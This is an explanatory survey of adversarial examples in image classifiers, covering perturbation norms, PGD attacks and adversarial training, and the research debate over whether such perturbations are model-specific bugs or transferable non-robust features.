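# Whether adversarial vulnerability has one cause or several

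## Adversarial examples, the proposed explanations, and how to tell one cause from several

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The attacker usually starts from a natural input, such as a photograph that the model classifies correctly, and changes it slightly. This change, called the perturbation, can be so small that a person cannot see it. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the practice to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by editing e-mails. About ten years later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that deep image networks fail under changes that people barely notice, and introduced the term "adversarial example".

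Researchers still disagree about why such inputs exist. Serban and colleagues found no universally accepted hypothesis, and five years later Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, saw no consensus on the mechanism. The explanations may compete, with most of them wrong. Or the term "adversarial example" may cover every wrong answer that an attacker can reach by a small change, and small changes may succeed for several unrelated reasons.

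### Budgets and norms

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. An attack on the image needs a limit, because an attacker who could change anything could replace it with a picture of a truck. This limit, called the budget ε, is defined only once we choose a norm, which is a way to measure the size of a perturbation δ.

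For ℓ1 and ℓ2 the formula is ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p equal to 1 or 2. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ0 norm is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changed.

The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the full amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1 on the rescaled range, gives a perturbation of size 1 in both of those norms but about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. The second perturbation is therefore smaller than the first in ℓ2 and ℓ1 but larger in ℓ∞.

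None of the norms matches human perception well. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a change to one corner pixel has the same ℓ∞ norm as an equal change to every pixel in the image.

### Attack and adversarial training

Attackers find perturbations using the same loss function that trains the network. This function, L, measures how far the model's output is from the right label y. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower L, while the attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the image x to raise it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

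Projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so each number moves by the step size α. If a number is then more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, starting from a random point within the budget. Seven steps could move a number 14 units, so without the projection it could exceed the budget. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, say "truck" for a cat, can run the same procedure to lower the loss for "truck" instead.

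Mądry and colleagues also gave the defence its usual form. Where S is the set of perturbations within the budget, they choose parameters to solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation in S that gives the highest loss on one image. The outer minimization is training, which looks for the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss on average over the data. Adversarial training approximates the solution by running PGD on each batch of training images and then updating the model on the attacked images with their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation then gives a direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the procedure lowers the loss in practice.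 Any resulting protection applies to perturbations in S, which is defined by one norm and one budget.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Strictly, an image should count only if no perturbation in S fools the model. Nobody can search the whole of S, so researchers count the images on which their attacks fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that every published figure is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. For instance, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

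### Three definitions of success

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of "a wrong answer" in the literature. Here h(x) is the model's answer on the original input, c(x) is the true label, and x′ is the perturbed input. An attack succeeds under *prediction change* if h(x′) ≠ h(x), under *corrupted instance* if h(x′) ≠ c(x), and under *error region* if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

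| Original image: a cat | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a cat; the model's answer goes from "cat" to "dog" | success | success | success |
| Now really a dog; the answer goes from "cat" to "dog" | success | success | no |
| Now really a dog; the answer stays "cat" | no | no | success |
| Still a cat; the answer was "dog" and stays "dog" | no | success | success |

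Two assumptions make the columns agree. If the model classifies the original input correctly, h(x) = c(x), and prediction change and corrupted instance are the same condition. If the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, c(x′) = c(x), and corrupted instance and error region are the same condition. Both assumptions are reasonable for a correctly classified photograph at 8/255, because a change that small doesn't make a cat look like a dog to a person. The second assumption fails at large budgets. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

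Outside images, even a simple rule can be robust under one definition and fragile under another. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules on strings of bits, and a made-up example illustrates the difference. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" exactly when four particular bits are all 1, but a learning algorithm has settled on a rule that requires those four and 36 more. Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker must change the learned rule's output from "no" to "yes". This takes about twenty flips, because about half of the forty bits in a random string are 0. Under the error-region definition, the attacker only has to make the output wrong. This takes about two flips, because setting the four relevant bits to 1 makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule's output stays "no".

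Some of the theory depends on whether an adversarial example is defined as a changed prediction or as an error. Ali Shafahi and colleagues used changed predictions and proved that, if the data are spread out enough, nearly every high-dimensional input has an adversarial example even when the classifier is perfect. A related theorem by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues counts inputs that an attacker can push into the error region, so it requires a classifier that already makes some mistakes. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) presents the two results together. Both are usually grouped under high-dimensional geometry, although they concern different events.

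### Eight proposed causes

Three of the main explanations attribute adversarial vulnerability to the training data. The simplest is that there is too little data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning a classifier that withstands ℓ∞ attacks can take far more examples than learning one that is merely accurate, and that this gap grows with the number of input dimensions (summarised by Serban and colleagues).

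A second group of researchers attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, argue that datasets contain many non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a model only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. In 2019 the paper set off a debate, framed as "two worlds", over whether perturbations carry real class information or exploit quirks of a single trained model.

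Label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training set, is the remaining candidate on the data side. Large networks can interpolate the training set, which means they fit every point exactly, including the mislabeled ones. If a cat image is labeled "dog", the network may then classify a small region of similar cat images as "dog" too, and an attacker could find that region.

Goodfellow and colleagues looked instead at the form of the model. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easy to train, and a linear function adds up small changes. If the weights have average size m, changing each of n inputs by ε can shift the sum by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m, although no input changes by more than about 0.031.

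Superposition is a cause inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, but this overlap creates interference, meaning that activating one feature partly activates others. Natural inputs produce little interference because they activate few features at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that natural data never produce, so that the interference adds up on a chosen target. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim more modestly that it is one sufficient cause.

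The other three explanations are geometric. In one, the cause is high dimension itself. In many high-dimensional spaces, most points lie close to any set that takes up a fair share of the space, a property called concentration of measure. Most inputs therefore lie close to a decision boundary or a region of errors.

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to tilted decision boundaries. Natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes correctly along the sheet but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet's surface, so a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

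Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to oversized class regions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as all inputs that the network classifies as "cat" with high confidence, and argue that this set extends in so many directions that every image lies close to it.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews two more explanations. Szegedy and colleagues originally guessed that adversarial examples sit in scattered low-probability pockets. Another view is that they are an unsurprising consequence of the errors models make under random noise.

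These causes lie at different levels (the data, the representation and the geometry), so two or more of them can be true of the same example. Suppose an attack makes a network call a cat a dog. The perturbation may have reversed a fur texture that predicts "cat" across the dataset. The network may have encoded that texture along a direction that overlaps with its direction for "dog". The image may also have crossed a decision boundary that was already close to the cat images. Gorton and Lewis interpret the main experiment of Ilyas and colleagues this way, as evidence about features that are useful and also interfere.

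Some pairs of explanations conflict. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that networks are too non-linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues that they are too linear. A less obvious disagreement is about what makes a feature brittle, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the data together with the attacker's norm. Stevinson and colleagues hold that the same feature could be robust in a network that encodes it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle in one that does not. Comparing which features are brittle in two networks that learn the same features from the same data, but arrange them differently, would distinguish the two views.

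Goodfellow and colleagues write that linear behaviour in high dimensions is *sufficient* for adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues write that useful non-robust features are sufficient for vulnerability to persist unless training prevents models from using them, and they add in a footnote that other phenomena may cause it too. Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness is impossible without shrinking the class regions, which, read strictly, also means that oversized regions are sufficient for vulnerability. Several sufficient causes can coexist. A single cause would also have to be necessary, and the case for necessity is much weaker.

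### Four tests for separate causes

The most direct test is to remove the proposed cause and attack again. If the vulnerability remains, something else is producing it. Stevinson and colleagues could do this in a toy network because they controlled its width. Once the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, it did not need overlapping directions, and a thousand attempted attacks all failed. The test is harder to run on full-sized networks. Gorton and Lewis could not directly adjust superposition in a real image network. Ilyas and colleagues needed an already robust model to filter non-robust features out of a dataset, so their filter may have removed other things too.

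The removal test can also mislead because, as Stevinson and colleagues remark, attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Suppose a network has one weakness that attacks can exploit at 2/255 and an unrelated one that they can exploit only at 6/255. An attack at 3/255 would suggest a single cause. If the first weakness were then fixed, a test at 4/255 would suggest that the fix was complete, while a test at 8/255 would suggest that it did nothing. Measuring robust accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets is therefore much more informative than a yes-or-no result at one budget.

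If two kinds of adversarial example share a cause, a repair that addresses the cause should help against both. Adversarial training is the obvious repair to try, because the experimenter knows exactly which set S it covered. Mądry and colleagues made an early check of this sort when they trained networks against ℓ∞ attacks and then attacked them under ℓ2. The experimenter must choose the budgets carefully, because the sets overlap. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 8/255 cannot change any single input value by more than 8/255, so a network that withstands the ℓ∞ budget automatically withstands this one. With an ℓ2 length of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit, so resistance is no longer automatic and the test becomes informative.

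A failure to carry over is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to resist only S, whatever the underlying cause. A success is a little easier to interpret, but a repair that makes the model react less to everything could suppress two causes at once.

A third approach is to measure the adversarial examples themselves. Tanay and Griffin compared perturbations against GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, with perturbations against logistic regression, a linear model, on handwritten 3s and 7s. The perturbations against GoogLeNet were imperceptible and looked like fine-grained noise, while those against logistic regression were plainly visible and resembled an average 3 minus an average 7. They took this as a sign of two different phenomena. They may be right, but the model and the dataset both changed between the two cases, and a single cause could well look different on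 digits and on photographs. A measurement is most useful when two explanations predict different values for it. For example, superposition yields a formula for the direction of the best attack in a simple network, which experimenters can compare with the direction PGD finds.

Tanay and Griffin also sorted adversarial examples into types using one measured quantity, the angle between a trained linear classifier's boundary and that of a baseline. The baseline was the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Type 0 examples affect the baseline itself. Type 1 examples appear when tilting the boundary away from the baseline's improves accuracy, and type 2 examples appear when it tilts further than accuracy requires. Better regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely) can remove type 2, but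 removing type 1 lowers accuracy. All three types arise within one mechanism, so differences in type, or even in remedy, do not by themselves establish separate causes.

A final test is whether every vulnerable system has the proposed cause. Goodfellow and colleagues used this test to argue against blaming depth or extreme non-linearity, since a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear apart from its output step, also fails under attack. The same example is evidence against treating superposition as necessary, because the classifier has no hidden layer in which to pack features. The converse test is whether a system can have the proposed cause without being vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker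 can reach its boundary only by turning the right half grey, which any person would notice. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to make a model vulnerable.

Defenders of a single cause can reply that such counterexamples are a different phenomenon, much as Tanay and Griffin say of the visible perturbations that fool linear models on digits. This reply may be correct, but defenders who use it keep their single cause only by accepting that there is more than one kind of adversarial example.

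## Perturbations that carry class information and perturbations that do not

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) sets out the two worlds that Ilyas and colleagues had described in the 2019 debate. Adversarial examples are bugs in World 1 and features in World 2.

The worlds differ in what a second network could learn from an adversarial example. Suppose a perturbation makes one network classify a photograph of a cat as a deer, and a second network trains on the perturbed photograph with the label "deer". In World 2, the second network can learn a faint pattern that real deer photographs also contain, and will then recognise real deer. In World 1, it can learn only a quirk of the first network, which does not help it recognise real deer.

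### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10. They first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to lower the network's loss for that class, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They then replaced the image's label with the target class and trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed, relabelled images. To a person, most of these images look unchanged and mislabelled. Finally, they tested the new network on unperturbed, correctly labelled test images.

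They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, they picked each image's target at random from the ten classes. In the deterministic version, they used the next class on the CIFAR-10 list as the target, so the target was "deer" for every cat and, because the list wraps around, "airplane" for every truck.

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The new network scored 63.3% after training on the random set and 43.7% after training on the deterministic set, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a version of ImageNet restricted to nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and fish, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, against 96.6%. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two outside researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reimplemented the experiment and reproduced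 the effect, though both were sceptical at first.

### Leakage of robust features

The random version is flawed because small perturbations can also carry traces of robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature f that equals 1 on cats and −1 on dogs. If an attack can move f by at most 0.1, the feature is robust, because the attack cannot change its sign.

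With random relabelling, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so f averages 0 over them. The attack then pushes every image towards its new label. In this group, that raises f to 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs, so the average becomes 0.1. By the same arithmetic, the images labelled "dog" average −0.1. The robust feature now weakly predicts the new labels, in the same direction as it predicts the true ones, so a network that learns from it can do better than chance on clean images.

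With deterministic relabelling, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog gets the label "cat". The attack lowers f from 1 to only 0.9 on the cats, and raises it from −1 to only −0.9 on the dogs. A network that relies on f will therefore learn that positive values mean "dog", and will misclassify clean cats and dogs. Robust features lower accuracy in this version, so any accuracy above chance must come from features that the attack did reverse.

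Goh (2019) measured the effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier to be robust on CIFAR-10 and taking its ten linear features, one for each class. Because the features are linear, Goh could calculate exactly how well they withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.25. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set using only these features. On clean images, the classifier trained on the random set scored 23.5%, and the one trained on the deterministic set scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

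Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the restricted ImageNet result. The correct total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so robust features could supply at least 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. The true share may be larger, since a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can.

A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They rebuilt both sets using an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so attacking it adds few of them to the images. A new network trained on the random set still reached 25.2% accuracy, close to Goh's figure, while one trained on the deterministic set reached 5.8%. The second network scored 65.5% when they shifted the test labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat,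 because it had learned to associate robust features with the wrong classes. By contrast, the network trained on the original deterministic set scored 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the correct ones.

Leakage matters for later work that uses only random targets. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target version to medical images and attributes any accuracy above chance to non-robust features alone. Goh's measurement shows that this inference is unsafe unless researchers also measure the leakage or run the deterministic version.

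Nakkiran noticed that the deterministic result also implies that an attacker could corrupt a classifier by making imperceptible changes to correctly labelled training images. Moving every label on the same perturbed images back by one place makes the labels correct again. This only renames the classes, so a network trained on this set should give 43.7% of clean test images the label one place before the correct one, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

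### Learning from mistakes without any perturbation

Even with leakage ruled out, the result might come from the second network copying the first, whose answers are the labels in both sets. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that this can happen without adversarial perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace then collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, labelled them with its wrong answers, and trained a new network on those images alone. The new network scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

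In another variant, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels then recognised 91% of real handwritten digits. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a special case of model distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this description. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs, and a second network can learn that association from the error. They argue that this is the transfer of features they had proposed, and that it would be useless if the features did not also predict the class of real images.

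Wallace's photographs are unaltered, so the second network can learn from visible cues such as the green background. In the deterministic set, however, only the perturbation can indicate the right label, because the visible content of every cat image indicates the wrong one. Wallace showed that networks can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but this does not explain how a network learns from the deterministic set. The distillation account also predicts that any large set of images labelled with the first network's answers should work, and Nakkiran found one that does not.

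### An attack that fools only one network

PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and Nakkiran suspected that this picks up real features along the way. Photographs of planes often have blue sky in them, for instance, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. To avoid this, Nakkiran changed the attacker's objective. Let F be the network under attack, F₁ to F₁₀ ten other networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, y the original label and t the target. The attacker looks for an x′ within the budget that minimises

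L(F, x′, t) + (1/10) · Σᵢ L(Fᵢ, x′, y)

The first term is the usual targeted attack on F. The second is small only when the ten other networks still give the original label. If the blue tint works on all the networks, it raises the second term, so the attack has to find a perturbation that works on F alone.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the new attack fooled F 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for PGD. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them. PGD's examples transferred with the same wrong label 52.1% of the time, while the new attack's examples did so 0.8% of the time. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the transfer rates were 82.5% for PGD and 1.7% for the new attack.

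Nakkiran repeated the deterministic relabelling experiment with these examples. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, scored against both the correct labels and the shifted ones.

| Experimenters | How they made the relabelled set | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran | PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
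| Nakkiran | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran | Non-transferring attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran | Non-transferring attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on the non-transferring examples learns to call cats "deer", as a person learning from them would. Its accuracy on the correct labels is below the 10% expected from guessing because it has learned consistently wrong labels.

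This failure alone does not prove that the perturbations carry no class information. The second term rewards the attacker for raising the other ten networks' confidence that the image is a cat, so the perturbation may add cat features as well as leaving out deer features. In the deterministic set, extra cat features would strengthen the link between cats and the label "deer" and further lower accuracy on correct labels.

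The random version is the better check because the original class has no bearing on the new label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran both versions on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with deterministic ones, while the non-transferring attack gave 11.3% and 7.8%. The 11.3% is barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and leaked robust features could have raised it, so the non-transferring perturbations contain very little that a new network can learn about the target class.

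Crawford and colleagues, who call non-transferring examples adversarial bugs, also found a difference that can be measured without a second network. They had trained their networks with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, which encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive them. They then applied the same changes to adversarial examples made with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. The non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the original image's label. The non-transferring attack seems to depend on an exact arrangement of pixel values that a slight rotation or crop destroys.

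They add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, because some class information may slip into even a non-transferring example.

### What Ilyas and colleagues had claimed

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* allows for other causes of adversarial vulnerability, although its title seems to rule out bugs. It claims only that networks would still be open to attack if every bug were repaired. In their later reply, Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they did not intend to make. Nakkiran's examples do not contradict the paper, and Nakkiran agrees that PGD finds features. Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and World 1 and World 2 describe different perturbations of the same images.

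One argument in Engstrom and colleagues' reply is weaker than it looks. They reasoned that if PGD added only a trace of non-robust features, a network trained on the deterministic set would still favour the shifted labels, whereas theirs favoured the correct ones by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run with ordinary PGD, the network did favour the shifted labels, by 40.4% to 23.7%. Its 23.7% accuracy on the correct labels is still well above chance, so the perturbations carried class information there too. But how strongly a new network relies on that information evidently varies with the norm, the budget or the architecture, all of which differed between the two experiments.

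The exchange does not establish how common each kind is. Nakkiran's 98.6% success rate means that almost every image has a non-transferring example within 8/255, but it does not measure what share of an ordinary attack's examples fail to transfer.

### What counts as a non-robust feature

Nakkiran also objected to the definition behind the experiment. For a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, and robustly useful if E[min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ)] is positive, where S is again the set of allowed perturbations. A useful non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robustly useful.

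Nakkiran calls this definition vacuous because every data distribution has useful non-robust features under it. Given any robust feature f, one can define a feature f′ that equals f on every image the distribution can produce and −f on every other image. This new feature predicts the label as well as f does, but a tiny change that takes an image off the distribution flips the sign of f′, so f′ is not robust.

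Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a similar problem with simple linear features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition of useful and non-robust. Suppose x₁ equals the label, 1 or −1, and x₂ is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature f = (x₁ + 100·x₂)/√2 has variance 1 and a correlation of about 0.71 with the label. An attacker who shifts x₂ by 0.1 changes f by about 7, more than enough to reverse its sign. So f meets the definition, although everything useful in it comes from x₁, which the attacker barely changes.

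Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but point out that the deterministic experiment rules them out. An attack on f would flip only the noise and leave x₁ in place. A new network would then learn to associate x₁ with the wrong label and fail on clean data, but the networks in the experiment succeeded. Goh agrees that the experiment separates the two cases, and considers it an open problem to find a definition that also does so. The evidence for World 2 therefore comes from the relabelling results, which don't depend on finding a better definition.

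Whether a feature is useful may also depend on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used another dataset from Ilyas and colleagues, in which each image matches its label only through non-robust features. Networks trained on it with labels classified ordinary images well. Li and colleagues then trained networks on the same images using three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches of a picture, and fitted a linear classifier on top. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust features.

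"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than real features of the images. The results also fit a weaker claim, that a network learning to fill in hidden patches gains little from encoding a pattern too faint to affect the picture, even if that pattern predicts the class well.

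## How the mix of the two changes with perturbation size

Nakkiran built non-transferring examples on purpose, so they don't show how often an ordinary attack produces similar ones. Crawford and colleagues estimated this by scoring each adversarial example, with low scores when the perturbation affects only the network under attack. By this measure, PGD relies heavily on adversarial bugs at very small perturbation budgets and hardly at all at the standard 8/255.

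### Scoring an attack with an ensemble

For each network they attacked, Crawford and colleagues trained four more with the same architecture and training procedure but different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities into a single prediction f̃, then compared f̃ on the original image x with f̃ on the attacked image x′:

score = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / d

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two lists of probabilities, P and Q. It is the square root of ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ). The divisor d is the average JS distance between unaltered images of the original class and unaltered images of the class the attacked network now predicts. Dividing by d corrects for confidence, since networks that give more extreme probabilities produce larger distances.

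Suppose the four networks give a typical cat photograph 98% "cat" and 2% "dog", and a typical dog photograph the reverse. With logarithms to base 2, d is about 0.93. An attack then makes the fifth network classify a cat photograph as a dog. If the other four still average 97% "cat" and 3% "dog", the JS distance is about 0.027 and the score is 0.03. If they average 3% "cat" and 97% "dog", the score is 0.98, because they respond almost as they would to a typical dog photograph.

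The scale is uneven between these extremes. In the same example, a score of 0.10 corresponds to an average of about 6% "dog". If the attack fully fooled one of the four networks and had no effect on the others, the score would be about 0.34. A score below 0.10 therefore means that the attack barely affected any of the four, but many examples that score above 0.10 would still not fool most of them.

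The score assumes that separately trained copies of a network rely on the same features of the data. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) supports this assumption with evidence that repeated training runs of one architecture give very similar decision boundaries. But the similarity depends on the network's width. Somepalli and colleagues also found that near the interpolation threshold, where a network is only just large enough to fit its training set, the boundaries break into many small regions that differ from run to run, so a low score would mean little for such a network.

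### Results at each budget

Crawford and colleagues ran 100 steps of targeted PGD under the ℓ∞ norm and scored only the attacks that succeeded. They used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, with a dash where they reported no figure.

| Dataset and training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
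|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |
| SVHN, ordinary | – | 34.7% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | – |
| SVHN, adversarial | – | – | 14.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 1.3% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was 66.5% at 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255 and 0.7% at the two larger budgets, so the first column covers only the easiest images to attack, about a third of the total. As a share of all test images, low-scoring examples rise from roughly 22% at 1/255 to 38% at 3/255, then fall to 14% and 0.2% at the two larger budgets.

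Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need a smaller perturbation than non-robust features do, and that PGD tends to find features when the budget is large enough to reach them. Their explanation is that predictive features influence the loss most during training, so the gradient tends to point towards them. This doesn't show that bugs disappear at larger budgets, because at 8/255 Nakkiran's attack found a non-transferring example for almost every image, while ordinary PGD found almost none.

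Adversarial training at 8/255 moved the change to larger budgets. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still classified 61.6% of images correctly at 8/255, and more than a third of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. Features accounted for almost all successful attacks only at 32/255. Budgets much larger than this can also change the true label, which is a separate problem.

On SVHN the shares also fall as the budget grows, but how many attacks count as bugs depends heavily on the cut-off. At 3/255, 14.3% of successful attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.01, compared with 0.4% on SVHN. With a cut-off of 0.10, the shares are similar, at 39.6% and 34.7%. If bugs were a sharply separate group with scores near zero, the choice of cut-off would matter much less.

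Crawford and colleagues also used the score to study the filtered dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, which was meant to contain only robust features. A network trained normally on their own version of this dataset had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Only 9.6% of successful attacks on the normally trained network scored below 0.10, which suggests that bugs were not the main cause of the gap, even though filtering the data need not remove them. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network had learned non-robust features again, because robust features can be made up of many non-robust ones.

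### Sharp minima and sharpness-aware minimisation

The deliberately made bugs rarely survived data augmentation, the random image changes used in training. Crawford and colleagues suggest that this fragility could serve as an alternative score, although the score would depend on how strongly the experimenter alters the images.

To look for the same fragility in the loss, they started from an adversarial example, moved the image in two random directions, and plotted the loss for the attacker's target class. The low-loss region was narrow around a low-scoring example, but around a high-scoring one it was about as broad as the region around a natural image. The published evidence is a few example plots rather than a measurement over many images.

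If bugs depend on sharpness, a training method that reduces sharpness should remove them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method, though it works on the network's weights rather than its inputs:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v, x, y) ]

Here v is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. SAM approximates the inner maximum with one gradient step and does not alter the images. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) explain why SAM might help against input attacks in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. If a layer computes Wx, changing the weights by v gives Wx + vx, and changing the input by δ gives Wx + Wδ. Both changes shift the layer's output, so later layers that tolerate one may also tolerate the other.

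Zhang and colleagues found that SAM raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against PGD at 1/255 from 37.9% to 51.2%, and accuracy on unperturbed images from 94.5% to 95.4%. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached 81.8% against the same attack but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 84.5%.

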